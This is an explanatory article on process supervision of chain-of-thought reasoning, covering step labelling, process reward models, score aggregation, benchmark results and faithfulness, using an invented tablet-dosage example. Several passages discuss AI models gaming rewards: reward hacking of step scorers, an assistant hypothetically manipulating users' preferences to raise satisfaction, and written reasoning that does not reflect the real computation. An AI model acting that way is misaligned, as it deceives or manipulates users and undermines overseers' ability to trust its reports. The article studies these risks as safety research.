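# Process Supervision of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning: What Correct Steps Guarantee and What They Leave Uncovered

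## Reasoning steps, their context and the ways to supervise them

Process supervision trains a language model to reason, or chooses among the solutions it writes, by scoring each written step. The simpler alternative scores only the final answer. Researchers developed the method on school mathematics and have since applied it to code, software agents and questions about documents. They wanted more correct answers, and some also wanted safer systems, on the theory that a model rewarded for good steps gains little from reaching a good-looking result by a bad route. How far that theory holds depends on what "correct" means for a step, since a step can follow logically from the previous one and still contradict facts the user supplied.

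The scores apply to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the term for a prompting technique. They showed a model a few solved examples in which the working came before the answer. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so the example works out that 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given a new question about a cafeteria's apples, the model wrote out similar working and correctly answered 9. When the examples showed only answers, it had answered 27. Wei and colleagues thought that writing out the steps let a model spend more computation on harder problems and helped people see how it might have reached its answer, but said that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open question.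 Current reasoning models write such text without any examples, often at great length.

The context is everything the task supplies: the question, its conditions and any documents or images that come with it.

### Where one step ends

A step is one unit of the chain (a sentence, a line or a paragraph) that gets its own score. The field has no agreed rule for where a step ends. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping long reasoning early, lists the main options, which are to cut at every sentence, cut at paragraph breaks, prompt the model to print a special marker between steps, or ask a model to divide the text. Sentences are often too small, because one mathematical move can take several of them. Markers depend on the model following an instruction it wasn't trained to follow. Most researchers settle for paragraph breaks, since models tend to leave a blank line between thoughts. Lightman, Kosaraju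 and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem in *Let's Verify Step by Step* by training their model to put each step on its own line.

The blank-line rule works well on short solutions. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) reports that solutions from the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B have about 16 steps of about 77 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is roughly what a person would call a step. The rule works less well for models that reason at length. *TRACES* reports that one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 14 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 469 on problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition. The AIME steps averaged under 28 tokens. A step that short may be only a remark that the last line needs checking, and it is hard to say what would make such a remark correct. To address this, *Giving Credit Where It's Due*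 merges neighbouring short steps until a long solution has at most 50.

The problem gets worse when researchers apply the method to a new field. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that a step in a derivation has little in common with a step in a program's execution. They give this as one reason step-scoring models transfer to new domains less well than models that judge only final answers.

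### Two kinds of feedback

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. When the correct answer is a known number, a program can give this feedback by comparing two strings. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so a person, or a substitute trained to imitate one, has to judge every step. The substitute is usually a process reward model (PRM), which takes the question and the steps so far and scores the latest step. The model that writes the reasoning is called the policy model.

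Outcome supervision gives full marks to a solution with the right answer, even if its steps are wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022), the first systematic comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task, presents one such solution as an especially bad case. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly gets 6 a day. It then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12.

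Projects differ in what they ask step labellers to look for. Uesato and colleagues asked them to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that contained wrong information or would have to be undone to reach the right solution. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues used three labels. A neutral step is appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and everything else is negative. These instructions required labellers to check more than arithmetic, since a step that was true but out of place in the problem should have been labelled negative. Whether a reward model learns to make that distinction from the labels is an empirical question.

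### The original safety case

OpenAI made the safety argument prominently in May 2023, when it announced the work of Lightman and colleagues. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that step feedback was better than outcome feedback for picking out correct solutions to competition-style problems. It also discusses alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to OpenAI, process supervision directly rewards the model for a chain of thought that humans endorse, which should also make the reasoning easier to read. Outcome supervision, in OpenAI's account, is harder for people to scrutinize and can reward a bad process that happens to end well.

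Researchers call the performance a model loses to a safety method an alignment tax. Companies under pressure to deploy their most capable model may reject a method that carries one. Process supervision was the safer method and also performed better, so its alignment tax was negative, "at least in the math domain". OpenAI hoped this would encourage adoption.

The underlying idea was about a year old. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research group building AI tools for reasoning, begins by observing that people trust many things without having watched them succeed. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go on, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Training on outcomes, by contrast, pushes a system to raise some measurement, and corrupting the measurement may be easier for a capable enough system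 than doing the work. Ought argued that if nobody optimizes for the measurement, the system has nothing to game, and called this "safety by construction". The essay also points out that in tasks such as forecasting decades ahead, the outcome arrives far too late to train on.

Uesato and colleagues illustrated the same worry with a hypothetical assistant. If it is trained on users' total satisfaction, it may nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences does not increase the reward for the earlier action, so training does not favour actions that cause such changes. They listed this as one of the motives for process supervision that were untested at the time.

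The argument is good, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that a person's approval of a step covers what matters about it. The second is that the approved text is the process that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that the second may not hold, since most of a model's reasoning happens inside the network and the written steps need not represent it. They also considered mathematics a favourable setting for testing the method, because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction.

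OpenAI said that nobody knew how far its results would generalize beyond mathematics. The method has since spread, and Zheng and colleagues list process reward models for code, images, robotics, web agents, medicine and finance. That does not show that the negative tax holds in those fields, and the first assumption is more doubtful outside mathematics. Kim (2026) argues in *PRO-Step* that when a model answers questions from retrieved documents, a step scorer has to judge both whether a step is logical and whether the evidence supports it. An annotator can check both at a glance in a two-line word problem, but with many documents, checking the evidence is a separate task.

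### Four answers about a box of tablets

An invented example shows how these judgements differ. According to a medicine leaflet, adults take 2 tablets twice a day, patients over 65 take half the adult dose, and a box holds 28 tablets. Mrs Ito is 70. How many days does a box last her? Here are four chains of thought that a model might write.

| Chain | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | The adult dose is 2 tablets twice a day, or 4 a day. Mrs Ito is over 65, so she takes half of that, 2 a day. A box holds 28 tablets. 28 / 2 = 14. | 14 days |
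| B | The adult dose is 2 tablets twice a day, or 4 a day. Mrs Ito is over 65, so she takes half of that, 2 a day. A box holds 24 tablets. 24 / 2 = 12. | 12 days |
| C | The adult dose is 2 tablets twice a day, or 4 a day. A box holds 28 tablets. At 4 a day, 28 / 4 = 7. | 7 days |
| D | The adult dose is 2 tablets twice a day, or 4 a day. A box holds 56 tablets. At 4 a day, 56 / 4 = 14. | 14 days |

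Chain A is correct. In B the model misreads the size of the box. In C it leaves out the age rule. In D it makes both mistakes, which cancel because one doubles the size of the box and the other doubles the dose.

A step is valid if it follows from the statements it relies on, whether or not those statements are true. Some authors call this local logicality. By this standard the working in all four chains is valid, because 24 / 2 = 12 and 56 / 4 = 14. A step such as 28 / 2 = 13 would be invalid. Other writers use the word more broadly. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that it can mean following from earlier steps or being correct, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also requires the steps to agree with one another and with the conclusion. The narrow sense is more useful here because it covers exactly what a checker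 can establish without opening the leaflet.

A premise, or starting claim, is grounded if the context states or supports it. "A box holds 28 tablets" is grounded, and the versions with 24 and 56 are not. Lee and Hockenmaier show how groundedness differs from validity with the sentence "Albert Einstein died in 1965". The sentence is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if it follows earlier steps in which Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76. A checker has to compare the sentence with the question to find the first fault and with the earlier steps to find the second.

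A step is sound if it is valid and rests only on grounded premises and earlier sound steps. The division in B is valid but unsound because it depends on the 24.

Chain C is harder to fault because its working is correct throughout. The adult dose is 4 tablets a day, the box holds 28, and 28 tablets at 4 a day last 7 days. The mistake is giving 7 as the answer for a woman of 70, and it doesn't appear in any line of the working. If the model had written "Mrs Ito takes 4 tablets a day", a checker could have caught that false sentence. Uesato and colleagues count the answer itself as a step, and it seems fair to say that C fails at that last step. But a checker will notice the failure only if it reads the answer together with the question and applies the age rule.

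*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied text, defines context faithfulness as the requirement that every claim in a step be stated in the context or validly deduced from it. For these chains it gives the same verdicts as soundness: A and C pass, B and D fail. The two criteria can still give different verdicts on a single sentence. Suppose D closed with "so a box lasts Mrs Ito 14 days". The leaflet implies this, so a judge who compares only that sentence with the leaflet will accept it, even though D bases it on a box of 56. The definition favours a stricter reading that rejects the sentence, because the model did not deduce the claim from the leaflet, but a hurried judge could easily apply the looser one.

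A and D pass a check against the answer key, and all four pass a check of validity alone. Only A passes both the answer key check and a check of its steps against the leaflet. The long-horizon tasks that Ought had in mind have no answer key, so C would pass there.

### The computation behind the text

None of these checks tests process faithfulness, which is whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Two models could both write chain A, but one might reach 14 by working through the steps, while the other might settle on 14 first, perhaps because its training data held a similar question, and write the steps afterwards. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the second case post-hoc reasoning in *FaithCoT-Bench*. Chain B may accurately record the computation of a model that took the box to hold 24 tablets and divided by 2. So a chain can be faithful to the process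 but not to the context, or the other way round, as Pham and colleagues also stress.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a process-faithful chain as one in which the information that decides the answer passes from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer. In an unfaithful chain, that information bypasses the written reasoning. Shen and colleagues treat the internal route as unobservable, which leaves indirect tests. Nwadike and colleagues propose altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. If the 28 in chain A is changed to 42, a model that works from its own text should now answer 21. If it still answers 14, the text was poor evidence of how the model reached 14.

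Lee and Hockenmaier note that the literature often uses "faithfulness" for both properties, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. The difference matters for OpenAI's argument about reasoning that humans endorse, because a labeller with the leaflet to hand can check whether a step is faithful to the context but cannot tell from the text alone whether the model used that step.

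## How process reward models are trained and used

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution in place of a human labeller. To train one, researchers sample many solutions from a language model, split them into steps, label each step, and train a second model to predict the labels. The trained model then scores the steps of new solutions, and a simple rule combines those scores into one number per solution, which researchers use to choose among several attempts or to train the policy model. Much of what can go wrong starts with the labels, because the model can at best learn what its labels measure, and the common kinds of label measure different things.

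### Choosing solutions to label

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label steps, so they wanted each label to improve the reward model. A random sample of solutions contains many obvious blunders, which are less useful to label. They therefore mostly showed labellers solutions that ended in the wrong answer but that their best reward model so far had scored highly. The model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these solutions. They retrained it on the new labels and repeated the process over ten rounds. In a smaller simulation, with a large reward model in place of the human labellers, they estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

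The result was PRM800K, a public set of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. About 73% of the labelled steps are correct, but only 14% of the solutions reach the correct answer. The filter excludes solutions that reach a right answer through bad reasoning, like the one about face masks or chain D about the tablets, so labellers would seldom have seen one.

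In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) treated any run of consecutive tokens as a step, instead of splitting solutions at line breaks, and aimed for about 16 steps per solution. They suspected that a reward model doesn't need the splits to follow meaning. This works for their labels, which come from sampling completions, but a step that stops mid-sentence may contain no claim that a person could check.

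### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer but no model solution, to avoid steering them towards one method. Applicants for the job had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative.

Stopping at the first error kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both methods indicate that every step is fine when a solution is correct and that a mistake exists when it is wrong, but only step labels show where the mistake is. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), another reason to label only the first error is that it becomes unclear what "correct" means for the steps after it. In chain B, one labeller could pass the division of 24 by 2 because the arithmetic is right, while another could fail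 it because the 24 is wrong.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, but according to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), they don't tie the reward model to one policy model.

### Labels from rollouts

A cheaper method needs only an answer key. A rollout is one sampled completion of a partial solution. To label step t, a program gives a language model the question and the first t steps, samples several rollouts and compares their final answers with the key:

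c(t) = correct rollouts from step t / all rollouts from step t

If 6 of 8 rollouts from a step end correctly, c(t) = 6/8 = 0.75. Some researchers train on 0.75 as a soft label. Others use a hard label, which is 1 if any rollout succeeded and 0 otherwise, so the same step gets a 1. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) popularized this way of training and applying reward models without human annotation.

A rollout label measures how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from a given step, not whether the step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, stress this difference in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They distinguish a process reward model, which evaluates the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success, and argue that training on rollout labels turns the process reward model into a value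 model. Correct first steps on a very hard problem can score 0 because the model completing the solution cannot solve the rest. A wrong step can score well because the model later corrects the error or makes a second mistake that cancels it.

Chain D shows the second case. Suppose the partial solution puts the dose at 4 tablets a day and then falsely states that a box holds 56. A rollout that divides 56 by 4 gets 14 days, the right answer, so a hard label marks the false claim as correct. A rollout that applies the age rule is more careful but gets 28 days, which is wrong, so it lowers the step's soft label for reasons unrelated to the false claim.

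The number of rollouts also grows quickly. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, calculate that 10,000 problems with 10 solutions of 8 steps each require 800,000 rollouts at one rollout per step. Eight rollouts per step would require 6.4 million.

Luo and colleagues reduce the number of rollouts with OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by binary search, starting with rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any of them succeeds, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. In their illustration, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4 and half succeed after step 6, but none succeed after step 7, so the method marks step 7 as the first error. With k rollouts at each point and M steps, the total number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM. The search assumes that the rollouts give no false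 signals, and a single completion that reaches the right answer by luck can send it into the wrong half.

OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from them. It favours rollouts that reached a wrong answer when most others from the same point reached the right one, on the theory that such avoidable mistakes are the most useful to learn from. Luo and colleagues generated 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 when they used the same amount of computation to run rollouts from every step. They trained on a random 1.5 million of the 15 million.

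SAPO scores every step with the current reward model and treats the step where the score drops most as the likely first error. It then checks this by running rollouts from that step and the one before it. Chen and colleagues report that this used a third to a half as much computation as labelling every step.

### Labels from judges and formal tools

A researcher can also prompt a strong language model to check each step, an approach known as LLM-as-a-judge. The labels are intended to mean the same thing as human labels, but they also contain the judge's errors. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes running the judge many times on the same solution and aggregating the verdicts, which requires neither human labels nor an answer key. Repetition should remove random errors, but not a misunderstanding that the judge has every time.

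Formal verification tools check statements written in a logical or mathematical language, so they can label reasoning steps without relying on anyone's opinion. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites work by Kamoi and colleagues (2026) that trains step verifiers with these tools instead of human annotation. *VeriBound* (2026) builds on the same idea and looks for mathematical bounds on how well these verifiers generalize. A formal tool can determine whether a step is valid, but a person or system still has to translate what the user wrote into formal premises. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also objects more generally that a process reward model is a learned judge regardless of how its labels are produced, so it remains opaque and open to gaming in a way that a direct programmatic check is not.

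*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a step scorer without step labels. It uses only final-answer labels and assumes that one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. The paper acknowledges that both language models and people write solutions that break this assumption.

### Training the scorer

With labels in hand, training is ordinary classification. Let c(t) be the label of step t and r(t) the score between 0 and 1 that the reward model gives it. The usual loss, which training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy summed over the labelled steps:

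L = −Σ [ c(t) log r(t) + (1 − c(t)) log(1 − r(t)) ]

For a correct step, c(t) = 1 and only the first term remains. A score of 0.9 then gives a loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. For a soft label of 0.75, the loss is smallest when the model outputs 0.75. Some researchers use the squared difference between score and label as the loss instead.

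The reward model is a language model adapted to score reasoning steps. The Qwen team started from models already tuned for mathematics and replaced the part that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs one number at the end of each step. Lightman and colleagues kept the token prediction and trained their model to predict positive, negative or neutral after each step. Both models receive the question as input, but the loss requires them to use it only where the labels depend on it.

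Researchers disagree about whether soft or hard rollout labels work better. Luo and colleagues found that soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy at classifying steps on a small test set, against 63.3% for hard labels. The Qwen team saw little difference on raw rollout data, but hard labels did much better once the team had removed doubtful examples. They argue that giving a correct step in a difficult problem a target of, say, 0.4 blurs the distinction between correct and incorrect steps that the model is supposed to learn. Their argument seems right if the aim is to judge steps, though it doesn't explain the result of Luo and colleagues. The Qwen team also tried requiring more of a step's eight rollouts to succeed before counting the step as correct, and performance fell as this cut-off rose.

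### Combining the scores

Comparing two solutions requires combining each one's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores. Others take the lowest score or only the last one. The choice matters in the following made-up case.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
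| Q | 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The product and the last step rank Q higher, while the minimum ranks P higher. P has no especially weak step, but any of its six steps could be wrong, and the product combines all six risks. This is correct if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were. If the scores are only rough ratings, the product mostly penalizes length. Lightman and colleagues noticed a slight bias against longer solutions, but the choice of rule hardly mattered in their experiments, with 78.2% of problems solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

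The choice of how to combine step scores matters more with rollout labels, because each score estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer. A good solution to a hard problem might score 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 as the remaining work gets easier. Multiplying these gives 0.15, which penalizes the solution for early difficulty it has since overcome. The Qwen team found that the last score worked best for reward models trained on rollouts, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels. They also point out that using only the last score moves a reward model away from its purpose of scoring steps.

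### Selecting and training with the scores

The simplest way to use a process reward model is best-of-N, where you sample N solutions and keep the one with the highest score. A common variant, weighted voting, adds up the scores of the solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions to the tablet problem give the answers 14, 14 and 7, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. Best-of-N returns 7, while weighted voting returns 14, whose scores total 1.1. Uesato and colleagues found weighted voting slightly better than best-of-N, but Lightman and colleagues found no noticeable gain from it.

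Step scores can also guide the model while it is still writing a solution. Beam search samples several partial solutions, keeps the few that score highest, extends those and repeats. An outcome check cannot guide this search, because an unfinished solution has no final answer to compare with the answer key.

Finally, the scores can be used to train the policy model. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each next step, kept the highest-scoring one and repeated this until the solution was complete. They then trained the policy on the resulting solutions and repeated the whole cycle, a method called expert iteration. Chen and colleagues averaged the step scores of each solution and trained the policy to prefer high-scoring solutions to low-scoring ones. Errors in the reward model matter more in training than in selection because the policy can learn to exploit them, a problem known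 as reward hacking.

### Conditional reward modeling

A standard process reward model has no built-in link between its step scores and the final answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build one in with a method they call conditional reward modeling. Their model predicts h(t), the probability that the solution enters a wrong state at step t, given that it had not done so before. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer yield the correct answer. The probability that the solution is still on track after t steps is then

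S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

and at the final step T, S(T) is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. If a three-step solution has h values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, S(3) is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). In the example the rewards are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.05, and they add up to −0.38, the logarithm of 0.68. All the doubt about the final answer is therefore shared out among the steps, with the largest share going to the second.

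Training uses both answer labels and step labels. The loss raises S(T) for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for solutions with wrong answers. For the wrong ones, it also raises the probability that the first wrong state occurred where the step labels place it. Because S(t) means the same thing in every solution, scores can be compared across solutions and even across questions.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained their model and the models they compared it with on the Math-Shepherd data. On MATH500, the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out of MATH, their model picked a correct solution from 128 generated by a small Qwen model 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a standard process reward model. With only 8 solutions to choose from, it was slightly behind, at 53.0% compared with 54.2%. Its advantage was larger in beam search with 100 samples and a different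 small policy model, where accuracy was 63.0% compared with 58.0%.

However, the steps are linked to the outcome only because the method defines a solution with the right answer as one that never entered a wrong state. Chain D ends at 14 days, so it counts as on track throughout, even though it states a false box size. Conditional reward modeling makes step scores better predictors of the answer, but those scores don't measure whether the steps agree with the leaflet.

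### The early results on GSM8K and MATH

The first systematic test of process supervision supported it less strongly than its later reputation suggests. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on the GSM8K word problems and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems a method gets wrong. Reasoning error is the share of solutions with a correct answer that contain at least one wrong step. People judged the steps on 200 problems per method.

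Their best system lowered final-answer error from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 16.8% came from a version of OpenAI's Codex with a reward model choosing among its samples, and the 14.0% from Google's PaLM, given only worked examples in its prompt. The reward model behind both new results was trained on final answers rather than step labels.

| Training of the policy | How it chose among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
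|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

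In the last two rows, the same reward model also guided the reinforcement learning. The big improvements come from imitating human solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as process supervision, and from adding a reward model of either kind. Which kind made little difference. The human ratings are too noisy to distinguish the bottom rows. The 3.4% could be as low as 0.0% or as high as 6.8%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find an error.

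Uesato and colleagues found a likely explanation in the outcome-trained reward model's step-by-step predictions, which agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. They warned that this might be specific to the dataset. On short arithmetic problems, learning to recognize correct steps may be a good way to predict correct answers. The process reward model also had much less training data, with human labels on only 1,560 solutions.

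Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more labels, harder problems and a policy model based on GPT-4. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and used the process reward model to select one, which was correct 78.2% of the time. That figure depends on having 1,860 attempts per problem, and they did not train the policy model on the scores. An outcome reward model, trained on 100 random solutions per problem, did slightly better than majority voting. The process reward model did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics-competition questions, with 100 samples each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

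The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the type of supervision. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they labelled the same solutions in three ways. Their large process reward model labelled each step in one version and each whole solution as correct or not in another, while the third version was labelled by checking only the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. The large model's labels for whole solutions also gave better results than answer checking, because answer checking accepts solutions that reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues think the results of Uesato and colleagues fit the same pattern, in which a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

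This is good evidence that step labels help a reward model select correct answers in mathematics. But Lightman and colleagues judged their reward models by the answers the models selected, and a reward model can select correct answers without being good at finding wrong steps.

### Good answers, missed errors

The Qwen team showed that a reward model's ability to select correct answers can differ widely from its ability to find wrong steps. They trained reward models on different labels and tested each on best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench. The best-of-8 test covered seven mathematics benchmarks and was scored by final answer. In ProcessBench, a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so a model that accepts every solution as correct scores badly.

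| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The rankings are reversed. The best-of-8 scores differ only slightly, and none of the three beat a plain majority vote, which got 66.2%. On ProcessBench, where the differences are large, the reward model trained on human labels scored ten points higher than the others with less than a third of the data. It also did best on olympiad problems harder than any its labellers had seen.

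Part of the reason is that the policy model can reach a correct answer through flawed steps. Manual checks found such steps behind a substantial share of its correct answers, and the share grew with problem difficulty. In best-of-8, a reward model loses credit for rightly marking down such a solution and keeps it by missing the flaw. The Qwen team collected the ProcessBench cases with a correct answer and a wrong step, and measured how often each reward model found the error. The model trained on the public Math-Shepherd data found 3.8% of the errors on average, and the one trained on PRM800K found 38.2%.

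Several public process reward models seem to have become outcome models. In four of the models the Qwen team examined, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score in a solution fell on the final step more than 40% of the time. Whether step scores are combined by product or by minimum, the lowest one dominates the result, so these models were largely grading the final answer.

Studies disagree on how often models reach right answers through bad steps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such cases were extremely rare on MATH-500 for every model tested, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The paper's explanation is that bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer because a mathematical problem has so many possible answers. The Qwen finding rests on human checks and was strongest on problems harder than those in MATH, so both results may hold. Checking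 the answer is much less effective at catching bad reasoning when there are few possible answers. When the 2026 paper tested models on choosing the better of two responses, where a guess is right half the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro combined the right choice with a flawed justification 26% of the time, and one 7-billion-parameter model did so 44% of the time.

The Qwen team's remedy was to keep a solution for training only if the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where its first error was. This filter kept about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 72-billion-parameter reward model reached an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.9 for an outcome-trained reward model of the same size. In best-of-8 the two were nearly level, at 69.3% and 68.9%, so step supervision would have seemed to add almost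 nothing if judged by that test alone. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to act as judge, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench without this special training.

Reported gains in accuracy need a similar check against simple baselines. Luo and colleagues raised a Gemini Pro model's score on MATH500 from 51% to 69.4% with OmegaPRM and weighted voting over 64 samples. An unweighted vote over the same samples scored 67.2%, so the reward model added about two points, more than reward models trained on PRM800K or the Math-Shepherd data added in the same test.

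### Reward models for models that reason at length

Nearly all these reward models were trained on short, tidy solutions. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested them with reasoning models as the policy, whose chains are long and full of checks, doubts and restarts. Across seven language models, process reward models improved the results of instruction-tuned mathematical models, which write conventional solutions, but did not improve the results of reasoning models and sometimes made them worse.

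To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues examined the Qwen team's reward model with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features that a person can try to interpret. Of the reasoning features they analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than mathematical content. This count doesn't measure how much each feature affects the score, so it doesn't follow that formatting determines 80% of the score. But it suggests how a reward model could do well on the kind of text it trained on and still misjudge equally good reasoning in another style. For example, textbook solutions don't contain lines such as "wait, let me check that".

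Reasoning models have meanwhile made much of their progress through an older method, reinforcement learning on outcomes that can be checked against known answers or program tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as a strong foundation for training them in mathematics and code. Many other tasks have no such check, so developers have to rely on learned reward models and language-model judges. Step scores would be most useful for these tasks, but rollout labels need an answer key, so developers would have to get step labels from people, judges or formal tools.

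## What correct steps guarantee about the conclusion

If every premise in a chain of thought is true and every step is valid, the conclusion is true. This is the best reason to check steps, because it lets a checker vouch for a conclusion without judging it directly. The proof is by induction on steps numbered 1 to n, where each step relies only on premises and earlier steps. Step 1 relies only on premises, which are true, so it is true. If steps 1 to k are true, step k + 1 follows validly from true statements, so it is true too. Therefore every step is true, including step n, the conclusion.

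Logicians prove the same thing about formal systems of deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* states that "no deduction takes one from true premises to a false conclusion". The University of Waterloo's *Soundness for Propositional Logic* proves this by induction on the number of lines, and lecture notes from Harvey Mudd College explain that the induction works because each rule of inference preserves truth. A formal system has only about a dozen rules, so a logician can check each one once. Reasoning in English has no such list of rules, so someone has to judge every step of a chain of thought separately, and each judgement can be wrong.

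The same induction works if "true" is replaced with "implied by the leaflet and the question". It then shows that every line of chain A, the correct answer about Mrs Ito's tablets, follows from what the user supplied. If a misprint in the leaflet makes the answer wrong, the reasoning is still correct. Premises that the context only makes likely are harder to handle, because a conclusion that needs several of them at once may itself be unlikely. Methods such as ARES therefore estimate a probability for each step.

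### What the proof takes for granted

Besides valid steps, the induction requires four conditions that are easy to overlook: the premises are grounded, the checker makes no errors, the checker has access to everything a step relies on, and the last claim answers the question.

Grounding can be tested with a checker built for it. A checker that compares each claim with the leaflet can catch the figure of 24 tablets in chain B, which a check of validity alone would miss.

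Dependencies are harder. Suppose a model shortens chain A to "Mrs Ito takes 2 tablets a day, and 28 / 2 = 14." The first clause relies on the adult dose, the age rule and Mrs Ito's age, none of which appear in the chain. A checker can reconstruct these from a three-line leaflet, but with a long contract or a codebase it may have to guess which premises the model used. Even when the chain is complete, the checker may see too little of it. Given only the latest line, it can't tell what "half of that" refers to. Some assumptions aren't stated anywhere, such as that Mrs Ito starts with a full box and never misses a dose.

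Chain C meets the other three conditions, but its last claim answers the question for a younger adult. A similar problem arises in formal proof, where a proof checker will accept a valid proof of a statement the user never meant to prove.

So a step checker in the narrow sense tests validity, but none of the four conditions under which validity is enough. People have to measure the checker's own reliability from outside, using labelled errors like those in ProcessBench.

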